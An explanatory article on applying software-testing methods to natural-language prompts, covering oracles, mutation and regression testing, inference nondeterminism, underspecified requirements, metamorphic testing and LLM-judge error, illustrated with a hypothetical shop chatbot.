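# Testing and debugging natural-language prompts with methods from software engineering

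## What does software testing assume, and how does a prompt differ from a program?

A language model is a computer program that continues text by repeatedly computing a probability for each possible next piece of text, picking one and adding it to the end. Large language models (LLMs) with further training in following instructions can carry out requests in plain English, so developers have used them to replace code. For example, a few sentences may now replace the rules a programmer once wrote for sorting complaints. Those sentences are a prompt, the natural-language text given to a language model. Engineers have begun to test prompts with methods from software engineering, but prompts lack several properties those methods depend on.

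Developers usually write part of the text, the system prompt, before the user adds a message. *PromptPex* (2025) describes a customer-support chatbot whose system prompt sets its role and limits the questions it will take and the answers it can give. Other prompts are templates inside program code, with gaps for the program to fill. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024) reproduces one from an open-source project. The program inserts a user's query and a list of Google results, and the prompt instructs the model to return only the link to a reputable site that holds the data.

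*Prompts Are Programs Too!* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines a prompt program as a prompt that accepts variable inputs and that a model executes inside an application. This definition excludes one-off questions to a chatbot. Only a prompt that will run again, on inputs its developer has not seen, needs a set of tests.

### How engineers test code

The *SWEBOK Guide v4.0* (2024), the IEEE Computer Society's reference work on software engineering, defines a test case as the input values, run conditions and expected outcome that a tester needs to run a program and judge the result. A set of test cases is a test suite. An oracle, which may be a person, a rule or another program, decides whether an outcome is acceptable, and sometimes its verdict has to be "inconclusive". No suite covers every input to a realistic program, so passing every test cannot prove that the program has no faults.

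Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, explain the oracle with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. One version in Python, where % gives the remainder after division, looks like this:

```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    if year % 400 == 0: return True     # line 1
    if year % 100 == 0: return False    # line 2
    return year % 4 == 0                # line 3
```

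The year 1900 is divisible by 100 but not by 400, so the right answer is False. An oracle for this function is easy to build because the calendar rule gives the correct answer for every year.

Mutation testing measures how good the tests are. A tool makes copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate change, and runs the test suite on every copy. If a test detects the change, the mutant is killed; otherwise it survives. Suppose the suite contains only 2023 and 2024, and a mutant returns True on line 2. Both tests still pass, so the mutant survives, which shows the tester that the suite needs a century year. Adding 1900 kills it. No test can kill an equivalent mutant, which behaves exactly like the original. Replacing "== 0" with "< 1" on line 3 produces one. The mutation score is the share of non-equivalent mutants that the suite kills. *Does mutation testing improve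 testing practices?* (2021) reports that developers at Google see surviving mutants during code review and can treat each one as a suggestion for a new test.

Regression testing means rerunning the suite after a change to look for behaviour that was acceptable before and is worse now. If someone deletes line 1 to tidy the function, the test for 2000, which passed before, will fail.

Fault localisation traces a failure back to the part of the program that caused it. Suppose line 2 of a leap-year function wrongly returns True. When the function is tested on 2023, 2024, 1900 and 2000, only the test for 1900 fails, and only that test ends on line 2, so line 2 is the place to look.

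Language models can play different roles in testing. A company checking whether its chatbot instructions work is testing a prompt. The model stays fixed, and the company can change the wording. A laboratory checking whether its new model gives dangerous advice is testing a model, with prompts as the test inputs. Developers also use models to write tests for ordinary code or to judge its output. Mughal and Bilal review that practice and exclude studies that test the model itself. This section covers only the testing of prompts and of models.

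### A prompt with six instructions

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promptware Engineering*, sketch a customer-support system that answers questions about refunds and deliveries. An imaginary online shop might run a system of this kind on the following system prompt:

1. Answer only questions about orders, deliveries and refunds.
2. Be polite and friendly.
3. Keep each answer under 80 words.
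4. Ask for the order number before discussing an order.
5. Never promise a refund.
6. If you cannot solve the problem, offer to pass the customer to a human colleague.

This looks much like a small program. It takes variable inputs, the customers' messages, and each line resembles a rule. A tester could write a test case in which the customer reports that a parcel arrived broken and wants the money back, and an acceptable reply asks for the order number, stays under 80 words and promises nothing. A few lines of code can count the words. Instruction 5 is harder to check because readers disagree about whether a sentence like "I'm sure we can put this right for you" is a promise or just a pleasantry.

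### Five assumptions behind the methods

Mutation testing, regression testing and fault localisation all assume that the tester can repeat a run and observe its execution, someone has specified correct behaviour, changes have local effects, and the platform running the program stays the same. Ordinary programs meet these conditions imperfectly, but usually well enough for these methods to work.

Chen and colleagues compare code with prompts on ten points, three about the language and seven about the environment that executes it. Their comparison covers most of the differences discussed in this section, but theirs is a vision paper with no experiments, and they say their framework is largely theoretical and still lacks an implementation and empirical validation. Much of the evidence here that the differences cause trouble in practice comes from Liang and colleagues, who interviewed 20 developers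 who had written a median of ten prompt programs each. Some of the developers came through the researchers' own networks, and they worked with models of the GPT-4 generation, so the interviews are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it goes wrong today. Liang and colleagues expected prompts to become less fragile as models improved.

**Repeating a run.** The leap-year function returns the same answer for 1900 every time it is called. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that programs can vary when they run several tasks at once or rely on outside services, but engineers can usually analyse and control that variation. Language models are normally non-deterministic, which means that the same prompt, sent to the same model with the same settings, can yield different outputs. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and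 Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this may persist even under settings meant to remove it. For example, the model may follow instruction 5 in one reply to the broken-parcel message and break it in the next.

A flaky test is one that sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nobody has changed anything. In ordinary code, it is a nuisance to track down and repair. With a prompt, the flakiness can come from the prompt under test, so a single pass is weak evidence. The pass rate, which is the probability that one run on a given test input produces an acceptable output, is more useful. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold, for example that outputs should be highly similar in at least 80% of runs, but concede that this leaves some of the uncertainty in place. Outputs can also be similar and still be wrong. Mutation testing is harder too, because a tester normally recognises a killed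 mutant by a difference between its behaviour and the original's, and the original prompt's outputs already differ from one another.

**Knowing what is correct.** The calendar rule exists independently of the leap-year function, so a tester can check the function against it. Liang and colleagues observe that a prompt is both the requirements and the implementation. Instruction 2, for example, requires politeness, and the shop may have no other document that defines it. Chen and colleagues add that natural language has no universal standard of correctness, and that a typing error that would stop a program from running may have no effect on a prompt or may subtly change its meaning.

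Even when the requirements are clear, many replies can satisfy them. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes correctness in such systems as "distributional rather than point-valued" and notes that acceptability can also depend on who is asking. A test that compares the output with one expected string will therefore reject good answers. Testers instead use human readers or an LLM judge, a language model that serves as the oracle, but the judge also makes mistakes. One developer whom Liang and colleagues interviewed blamed the judge for about 10% of failing tests.

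Mughal and Bilal stress that for most real programs, as for prompts, nobody knows the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. Prompts make this problem worse, particularly when their writers leave out requirements that they still expect the model to meet. One interviewee said, "I knew what I wanted 20% of the time", and worked out the rest by watching the model.

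A change to one part of a program can break another, which is why programmers run regression tests. But a programmer who edits one function can trace which others depend on it. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the explicitness of programming languages, which lets tools analyse the flow of data and control. They don't list the locality of changes separately among their ten points, and the interviews give better evidence that a change to a prompt can affect the rest of it. Eight of the 20 developers reported that a prompt had become worse during development, often because they had added requirements. One said that earlier instructions would then "deactivate".

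Wording can also have effects that are hard to predict from its literal meaning. One developer wanted code explanations that a sixth grader could understand, but the model produced long ones. When the developer added to the prompt that sixth graders don't really like reading, the explanations became shorter.

The shop might add a seventh instruction, to apologise for late parcels, and find that the chatbot now breaks instruction 5 more often. Google keeps mutation testing practical partly by mutating only the code that a developer has just changed. This shortcut is riskier with a prompt, because adding a new instruction can make the chatbot follow an unchanged one less reliably.

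A regression test is easiest to interpret when only the program has changed between two runs. For a prompt, the model takes the place of the environment that executes code. Chen and colleagues describe the model's capabilities as unclear and evolving, so the prompt needs to be tested again when the model is updated. One interviewee recalled that moving to a slightly newer version of a model "broke almost everything", and the team had to rewrite many prompts. Another interviewee had code that used a fixed pattern to extract parts of the model's output, and it stopped working when a different model used a different format.

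Compilers and software libraries also change, and sometimes break programs. But a new release of Python should not change the answer for 1900, whereas the shop can have a regression without changing any of its six instructions.

**Watching the program run.** Fault localisation on the leap-year function depended on knowing which line each run had reached. Programmers can also set a breakpoint, which pauses a program at a chosen line so they can inspect its variables. One developer told Liang and colleagues that "there's no such mechanism for prompts". The model receives all six of the shop's instructions on every run, and its reply doesn't show which ones influenced it. Chen and colleagues also note that when a conventional program fails, it can stop with an error message and a trace of the steps that led there, whereas a language model tends to produce an answer anyway, which may be fluent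 but wrong.

Because they could not see the execution, six of the interviewees resorted to trying changes more or less at random until the fault went away. Five asked the model to explain its behaviour. They found the explanations helpful, though Liang and colleagues cite research showing that such explanations do not faithfully reflect how the model reached its output. Chen and colleagues propose recording everything visible from outside, including the exact prompt, the model version, the settings and the conversation so far. This lets a tester rerun the prompt under the same known conditions, but the steps between prompt and reply remain hidden.

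### Where ordinary tests still work

These difficulties affect only part of the application. Ma and colleagues divide an application built on a language model into three layers: an outer shell of conventional code, a layer that assembles the prompt, and the model itself. Established tests apply directly to the shell. In the shop's system, a plain test with an expected value is enough to check that the code that looks up an order number finds the right order. The layer that assembles the prompt needs both conventional checks on its logic and some assessment of what the resulting text means.

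A fault in one layer can also cause a failure in another. A formatting error in the shell can produce a malformed prompt, and the model may then give a strange reply even though the six instructions and the model have no faults. The shop's developers should therefore check the text that actually reached the model before rewriting instruction 5.

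## Why does the same prompt give different outputs, and can the variation be removed?

When the shop's chatbot answers the same message differently on two runs, the likely causes are random word choice and rounding errors. The software that runs the model normally picks words partly at random, by design, and a developer can switch that off with one setting. Rounding errors in the model's arithmetic cause most of the remaining variation. Removing that variation takes more work and usually slows the model down.

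### How a model picks the next token

To predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), a model first gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software then converts these scores into probabilities with the formula below, where z is a token's score and T is the temperature, a number the developer sets.

```
probability of token i = exp(z_i / T) / (sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j)
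```

Suppose the chatbot has begun its reply about the broken parcel with "I'm sorry to hear that. We". Only three tokens could plausibly come next: "can" with a score of 2, "need" with 1 and "will" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. A lower temperature increases the differences between the scores. At 0.5, "can" rises to 87% and "will" falls below 2%. At 2, "can" drops to 51% and "will" rises to 19%.

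The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. At temperature 1, about one run in eleven therefore continues with "We will", which could easily become "We will refund you today" and break instruction 5.

At temperature zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead takes the highest-scoring token at every step, which engineers call greedy decoding. A tester can also leave the temperature up and fix the seed, the starting number from which the software generates its random draws. But as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed controls only the draws and doesn't prevent small differences in the scores.

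### Rounding errors at temperature zero

Greedy decoding should produce the same reply every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) tested this by running the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. Each run generated 1,000 tokens. There were 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens and first differed when giving Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

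The differences start with how computers add. They store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A language model adds very long lists of numbers to compute each score.

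Researchers have disagreed about why the order of additions would change between runs. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, gave a common explanation: a graphics processor (GPU) does many additions in parallel, and their scheduling determines the order. Thinking Machines Lab found this explanation incomplete. Its researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result, down to the last bit. The routines that language models normally use add numbers in a fixed order as long as the input size stays the same.

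To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of that batch can change from one run to the next. The server's routines split up long sums differently for batches of different sizes, which affects the rounding. The broken-parcel message might share a batch with two other requests in the early morning and with thirty in the evening. The other customers' words don't get into the reply, but the number of requests can alter it. If all the same requests arrived again in the same groups, the server would produce exactly the same outputs, but an individual user can't control how requests are grouped.

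Rounding changes the top token only when two tokens are nearly tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran each text through a small Qwen model, first alone and then in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), and in every case the top two scores had been less than 0.05 apart. Nothing changed when they ran each text alone a second time, so batching caused the changes.

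The number format also affects how many tokens change. In another test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, the batch changed 45 tokens with float16, 320 with bfloat16, and none with 32-bit numbers. Float16 and bfloat16 both use 16 bits, but bfloat16 keeps fewer significant digits.

A single changed token can alter the rest of a reply, because the model continues from the text it has already produced. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. The two replies to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs matched for almost no tokens before differing again.

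A reply can change without becoming wrong, as the Feynman example shows, so the effect on test scores has to be measured separately. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The results varied most for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out long calculations before it answers. Across the 12 set-ups, the standard deviation was about 9 percentage points for its accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and about 9,000 tokens for the length of its answers. Nine points on AIME'24 is fewer than three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation of the same model's accuracy was about 1 point. Rounding can therefore change the score on a small test considerably, while many of its effects cancel out on a large one.

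### What repeatable output costs

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. All 1,000 replies about Feynman were then identical. In a separate speed test, a smaller model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after the lab improved one routine. The researchers had not tried hard to optimise their code.

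SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, then added a deterministic mode based on this work, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. Gond and colleagues found that the mode reduced the number of tokens processed per second by 24% to 36%, depending on the workload. It also slows down requests that don't need it. When one of 11 simultaneous requests required a repeatable answer, output for the whole group fell from 931 tokens per second to 415.

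The LLM-42 system generates text at full speed, then rechecks recent tokens in groups of a fixed size. If a token doesn't match the recheck, the system discards it and everything after it, and continues from the corrected token. In the test with 11 requests, this produced 911 tokens per second. At that speed, it could be practical for a company to make only its test runs repeatable, but its customers would still get the variation removed from the tests.

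Batch invariance on one type of GPU does not guarantee the same output on another, because different GPUs do the arithmetic differently. Yuan and colleagues reduce this variation by storing the model in 16 bits and calculating in 32, which makes the rounding errors so small that they rarely change a token. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, also fixed the order of the additions. The calculations they rewrote, which make up most of the model's work, gave identical bits on three generations of NVIDIA GPU. Their system ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as Yuan and colleagues' method.

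Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried changing the model instead of the software that runs it. They trained small models to leave a wider gap between the top two scores, so that the top choice would flip at fewer steps. The share of answers that differed between batch sizes of 1 and 32 fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

A developer who tests a system with texts of only one length can wrongly conclude that it is repeatable. In one set-up that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured, batching had no effect on texts of 512 tokens at any of the three batch sizes they tried. With texts of 384 tokens, it changed the scores at more than half of all steps for two of those batch sizes.

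A changed prompt can also be mistaken for a hardware effect. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template for one Llama model inserts the current date into the system prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, the new date changed the prompts and raised the share with differing outputs by up to 37.6 percentage points, which looked like the result of hardware differences.

### A repeatable test and the next customer

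Suppose the shop uses deterministic inference with the temperature set to zero, and its prompt passes the broken-parcel test. Rerunning the test would produce the same reply every time, so the shop would learn nothing new. Without deterministic inference, repeated runs help the shop estimate the pass rate, and the number it needs depends on how precise it wants that estimate to be.

The test message was "My parcel arrived broken and I want my money back." The next customer writes "box came smashed, refund pls". The new wording can change every score in the calculation by much more than a rounding error. The reply to the second message is as repeatable as the reply to the first, but it may promise a refund every time.

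If a chatbot's output is perfectly repeatable, any one wording of a request either always passes or always fails. Customers might describe a broken parcel in ten equally common ways, of which a tester has tried only one. If the chatbot fails on three of the ten, 30% of those customers get a bad reply, even though identical runs always give the same output.

Outputs can also change when a provider updates a model without changing its name. Deterministic inference makes each version's replies repeatable, but the same prompt can get a different reply from the new version.

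Testing at temperature zero is also risky when the live chatbot runs at a higher temperature. In the earlier example, greedy decoding always picks "can", so the shop would never see "We will" in its tests, though customers would still get it in 9% of runs.

### Does wording matter as much as the scores suggest?

Many studies have found that rephrasing a prompt changes how well a model performs. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) reviews several of them, including one benchmark where even strong open models did much worse with the least favourable of several equivalent phrasings. It was hard to predict which phrasing would do worst.

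Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Flaw or Artifact?* that crude scoring caused much of this variation. A program that looks for "(B)" marks "the second option" as wrong. If one phrasing of the prompt encourages the first style of answer and another the second, the score changes even though the model's knowledge hasn't. Some tests don't use the model's written answer and only compare the probabilities it assigns to the options, which can also favour one format over another.

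To check, Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of the instructions and compared the usual automatic scoring with an LLM judge. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the usual scoring. With the judge, the standard deviation fell from 28 points to half a point. The ranking of the models also became much more stable. On mathematics problems, where the usual scoring already recognised equivalent answers, the two methods gave similar results. The mathematics result supports the objection, because it suggests that careful scoring matters more than using a language model to do it.

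But a stable average can hide changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 versions. Only 73% of the questions got the same verdict every time, ranging from 88% for short factual questions to 52% for very difficult science questions. On the other 27%, at least one version turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, and these changes largely cancelled out in the average. That may be acceptable when comparing models on a benchmark, but an average is less useful to the shop, because good replies to other customers don't help the one whose phrasing produces a false promise.

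The remaining 27% may not all be due to wording, either. Hua and colleagues used greedy decoding to make the outputs deterministic, but the experiments on batching show that greedy decoding alone does not guarantee this. Some of the changed verdicts may have come from rounding. To separate the two effects, a tester would have to run each wording several times or vary the wording under deterministic inference. This is one of the best uses for deterministic inference in testing, because any remaining difference must come from the tester's change.

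*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures prompt sensitivity without grading answers. It breaks down a model's output score into the contributions of different combinations of input words, then measures how much those contributions shift after a small, irrelevant edit. Across 50 open models, sensitivity was lower in larger models, in models with further supervised training, and when the prompt included worked examples. These shifts do not always change the answer, so the study is better evidence of what reduces sensitivity than of how often users will notice it.

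### How consistent are current models?

Most of these experiments used small or older models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind published in November, tested 18 recent models on a benchmark of 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants.

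Kelly and colleagues found that the five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When success meant being right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%. The best model reached 92.4%, and the lowest-scoring one got 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies the best model as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The top five all scored 100% on the more lenient family measure, which gives credit for succeeding at least once in several tries, so they were able to do these tasks but did not do them every time.

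Part of the drop comes from requiring every answer to be right. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The lower score may not mean that the variants exposed a new weakness, but it is still the more relevant number for anyone who needs a system to work every time.

The benchmark is also harder than a random sample of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. According to Faisal, the variants can change the objects or the layout as well as the wording. The consistency score combines variation between runs with sensitivity to these changes, so it cannot show how much each contributes.

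A text-only chatbot may do better than these figures suggest, since mistakes in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. A group of 13 families in the benchmark tests strict prohibitions and formatting rules, and these are the closest match to the shop's system prompt, which includes "Never promise a refund" and an 80-word limit. But every task in the benchmark is a single question and answer, whereas the shop's chatbot has to keep following its instructions after the customer has replied several times.

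## How can a test decide what is correct when the prompt does not say?

Suppose a customer tells the shop's chatbot that a lamp arrived with a cracked base and gave her an electric shock. The chatbot apologises, asks for the order number and stays under 80 words. The reply follows all six instructions in the prompt but doesn't tell her to unplug the lamp. Most people would call that a bad reply, but a test based only on the prompt would pass it.

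Software engineers call the difficulty of deciding whether an output is correct the oracle problem. Many developers read the outputs themselves, but Chen and colleagues note that this is slow and introduces the readers' biases. Other oracles take less work, but they all require some description of a good output, and the prompt usually gives only part of it.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

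In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet requirements the prompt omits. They call a prompt underspecified when it leaves out essential requirements and so allows several valid but inconsistent behaviours.

The researchers chose three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. For each task they collected 20 plausible requirements from published prompts, a model-generated list of possible failures, and model-generated critiques of actual outputs. Three people marked the requirements they thought important, and the researchers kept any that at least one person had marked. The travel list included mentioning visa rules and warning about bad weather.

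Each test prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements. The researchers rotated the selection so that every requirement appeared in half of the prompts. They ran each prompt on 100 inputs and checked every output against all 20 requirements, including the ten the prompt left out. They used Python scripts for some checks and an LLM judge for the rest. A person who reviewed 1,095 of the judge's verdicts agreed with about 96% of them.

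The first experiment used Llama 3.3 70B, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and o3-mini. Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the share of outputs that met it by an average of 22.6 percentage points. But in 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for format requirements, such as starting with a summary, and 22.9% for conditional requirements (those that apply only to some inputs), such as telling a customer to unplug a dangerous lamp.

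Developers tend to put the wrong requirements in their prompts. Models met 65.2% of the requirements from published prompts even when the prompt left them out, and only 14.3% of the requirements in those published prompts were conditional.

An update can also remove behaviour that a model shows by default. To measure this, Yang and colleagues compared three versions each of GPT-4o (13 May, 6 August and 20 November) and Llama 70B (3, 3.1 and 3.3), all released in 2024. Results got worse in 22.9% of cases. Among unstated requirements, 5.9% fell by more than 20%, almost twice the share among stated ones. In a repeat with health advice and lesson plans, the shares were 4.3% for unstated requirements and 2.3% for stated ones. In one of the sharpest falls, GPT-4o's outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim between the May and August versions.

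Sharp falls were uncommon for any one requirement. But at a rate of 5.9%, a prompt with 20 unstated requirements would have about one sharp fall per update, and a test suite that covered only the stated requirements would miss that fall. The exact rates come from older models, though the researchers saw similar results on the two extra tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer reasoning model.

One remedy is to state every requirement in the prompt, but models followed long lists less reliably. They met 98.7% of requirements when the prompt stated one at a time. With 19 in the same prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted. For example, models asked for both beginner-friendly explanations and descriptions of error handling got worse at one or the other. Models also did worse on some requirements that had no obvious conflict. GPT-4o, for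 instance, almost stopped using analogies and examples when the list was long.

Developers also have to discover a missing requirement before they can state it. Yang and colleagues calculate how many outputs a developer must read to have a 95% chance of noticing one:

```
outputs to read = log(1 - 0.95) / log(1 - r × v × n)
```

Here r is the share of inputs to which the requirement applies, v is how often the model violates it on those inputs, and n is the chance that the reader notices. If a requirement applies to 20% of inputs and the model violates it half the time, an attentive reader needs to read 29 outputs. If only 1% of the shop's customers report a dangerous product and the chatbot omits the warning half the time, the number rises to 598.

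### Faults in the prompt and faults in the model

After a bad reply, the developer has to work out whether the prompt or the model caused it. In *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) sort prompt defects into six groups: what the prompt asks for, the content that goes into it, its structure and formatting, its handling of earlier conversation, its cost and speed, and its upkeep as part of a larger program. They built the list from research papers and companies' guidelines, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often each defect occurs.

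The missing warning about the lamp belongs to the first group, along with ambiguous and conflicting instructions. A developer can look for these by reading the prompt. Other failures come from the model or the software that runs it. The model may ignore a clear instruction or lose the start of a long conversation. To find these failures, the developer has to run the prompt on realistic inputs and count how often it fails. Tian and colleagues recommend both kinds of check.

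It can be hard to tell whether the prompt or the model caused a failure. *PromptPex* discusses a prompt that asks for a word's part of speech and says "Return only the part of speech tag." GPT-3.5 often put "Output:" in front of the tag, which plainly breaks the instruction. The open-weight model gpt-oss sometimes added its reasoning. The researchers blame the prompt's wording for the added reasoning, because "only" could mean giving the abbreviated tag without the full name. Someone else might blame the model for an unlikely reading.

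Tian and colleagues avoid such disputes by defining a defect relative to a particular model, its settings and a standard of acceptance. By that definition, a prompt can become defective without anyone editing it, as happened to the prompts that depended on GPT-4o producing easily skimmed text by default.

### Extracting rules from the prompt

PromptPex, developed by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington, builds an oracle from the prompt. It uses GPT-5 to extract a description of valid inputs and a list of rules for the output. For the shop, the rules might include "The reply must be under 80 words" and "The reply must not promise a refund."

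The tool then writes the opposite of each rule and generates test inputs from both versions. The opposite rule "The reply must promise a refund" might produce the customer message "Just tell me yes or no, am I getting my money back?" This message is a harder test of instruction 5 than an ordinary complaint would be. An LLM judge then checks whether each output complies with the original prompt.

The researchers tried this on 22 prompts and four models: gpt-oss, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 1B. For comparison, they asked GPT-5 to write tests directly and gave it detailed advice on how to write good ones. PromptPex's tests produced a higher average share of non-compliant outputs than GPT-5's on all four models, especially on gpt-oss, the strongest. Tests based on the opposite rules produced more failures than tests based on the original rules.

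Gpt-oss broke the fewest rules and Llama 3.2 1B was among the worst, as their sizes would suggest. But Gemma and Qwen did well on the part-of-speech prompt, so the tests could help a developer find a small, cheap model that is good enough for one job. The researchers ran each test only once, so small differences on individual prompts are unreliable. They also counted a test as better when it produced more failures, so a false alarm from the judge raised the tool's score as much as a real fault did.

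Compliance is also a weaker standard than correctness. The judge is given the prompt and the output but not the input. If the model labels "quick" as a verb in "the quick brown fox", the answer passes because "verb" is a valid tag. In the shop example, the judge can't properly check instruction 4 because it can't tell without the customer's message whether she has already given her order number.

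The method is also circular, because rules extracted from the prompt cannot reveal what the prompt omits. None of the shop's six instructions mentions dangerous products, so a faithful list of rules wouldn't either. The researchers found that 89% of the extracted rules were grounded in the prompt, and they treat a high percentage as a sign of quality. That makes sense for testing whether outputs follow the prompt, but a high percentage is little evidence that the prompt is complete.

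The ungrounded rules can reveal some of what the prompt leaves open. For a prompt that sorts news articles into categories, GPT-5 added a rule that the output must contain only the category name. The prompt hadn't settled whether an explanation was allowed, so a developer who reads the rule can then decide whether to allow one. But this only works for gaps that GPT-5 happens to fill. In the underspecification study, the largest share of requirements (41.7%) came from examining outputs, which PromptPex does not do when it extracts its rules.

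### Comparing the outputs for related inputs

A tester can sometimes find a fault without knowing the correct output for any input. A metamorphic relation is a rule for how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* gives the example of a model that labels text as positive or negative. Replacing a word with a synonym shouldn't change the label. If the label changes even though the synonym kept the meaning, at least one of the two labels is wrong.

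The shop could use several relations. The chatbot should ask for the order number whether the customer writes "My parcel arrived broken and I want my money back" or "box came smashed, refund pls". It should stop asking when the number is added to either message, which tests the part of instruction 4 that PromptPex's judge can't check. Adding "it gave me an electric shock" to a complaint about a lamp should change the reply. If it doesn't, the chatbot has missed something important, even though the prompt never mentions shocks. A relation can therefore test a requirement that the prompt doesn't state, provided somebody thinks of it.

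Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 relations from 44 papers and tried 36 of them. They ran about 561,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, using tasks such as answering questions about a passage and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On average, the outputs violated the relation in 18% of tests, but the rate ranged from 0% to 80% across relations.

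The datasets also contained correct answers, which showed what the method missed. The model's answer to the original input was wrong in about 37% of tests, and in 27% of tests it was wrong but the relation still held. The relations therefore missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong original answers. A model that gets a text wrong will often get a paraphrase of it wrong in the same way. If the shop's chatbot promises a refund to both customers with broken parcels, it passes the test even if the promise is wrong.

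The method did find other faults. In about 11% of tests, the original answer was right but the relation was violated, which usually points to an error on the altered input. Some of these violations were false alarms, for example because the alteration had changed the meaning of the text. Cho and colleagues checked 937 violations by hand and put the share of genuine faults at around 60%.

Non-determinism can also produce false alarms. Cho and colleagues did not find flakiness a major concern, but many of their tasks had short answers from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "neutral". Free-form replies vary more, so the shop would need to run each message several times before comparing the results.

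A test would also need a way to compare answers. For longer answers, Cho and colleagues used a small language model to score how similar two texts were and treated a score above 0.8 as a match. This is a crude check for a chatbot, since "We can refund you" and "We can't refund you" share nearly all their words but have opposite meanings.

Cho and colleagues changed the input text but not the prompt. A tester can apply the same idea to the prompt, for instance by reordering the shop's six instructions and checking that the replies are still acceptable. Any such check on free-form text needs something that can interpret the replies, usually an LLM judge.

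### How a judge's mistakes change the score

A judge can reject a good output or accept a bad one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how these two mistakes affect a pass rate. In simplified notation, their formula is:

```
apparent pass rate = p × a + (1 - p) × b
```

Here p is the true pass rate, a is the share of good outputs the judge accepts, and b is the share of bad outputs it accepts.

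Suppose the shop's judge accepts 95% of good replies and 20% of bad ones. If 90% of the replies are good, the apparent pass rate is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20, or 87.5%. If the share of good replies falls to 80% after a model update, the apparent pass rate becomes 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20, or 80%. The apparent rate has fallen by only 7.5 points, although the true rate fell by 10.

| True pass rate | Pass rate the judge reports |
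|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 90% | 87.5% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 70% | 72.5% |
| 50% | 57.5% |

The judge gets the second figure right because its mistakes happen to cancel out. Out of 100 replies, it wrongly rejects four of the 80 good ones and wrongly accepts four of the 20 bad ones. If more than 80% of the chatbot's replies are good, the judge underestimates that share, and if fewer are good, it overestimates it. It also shrinks every change by a quarter, because a minus b is 0.75, so small declines are harder to detect.

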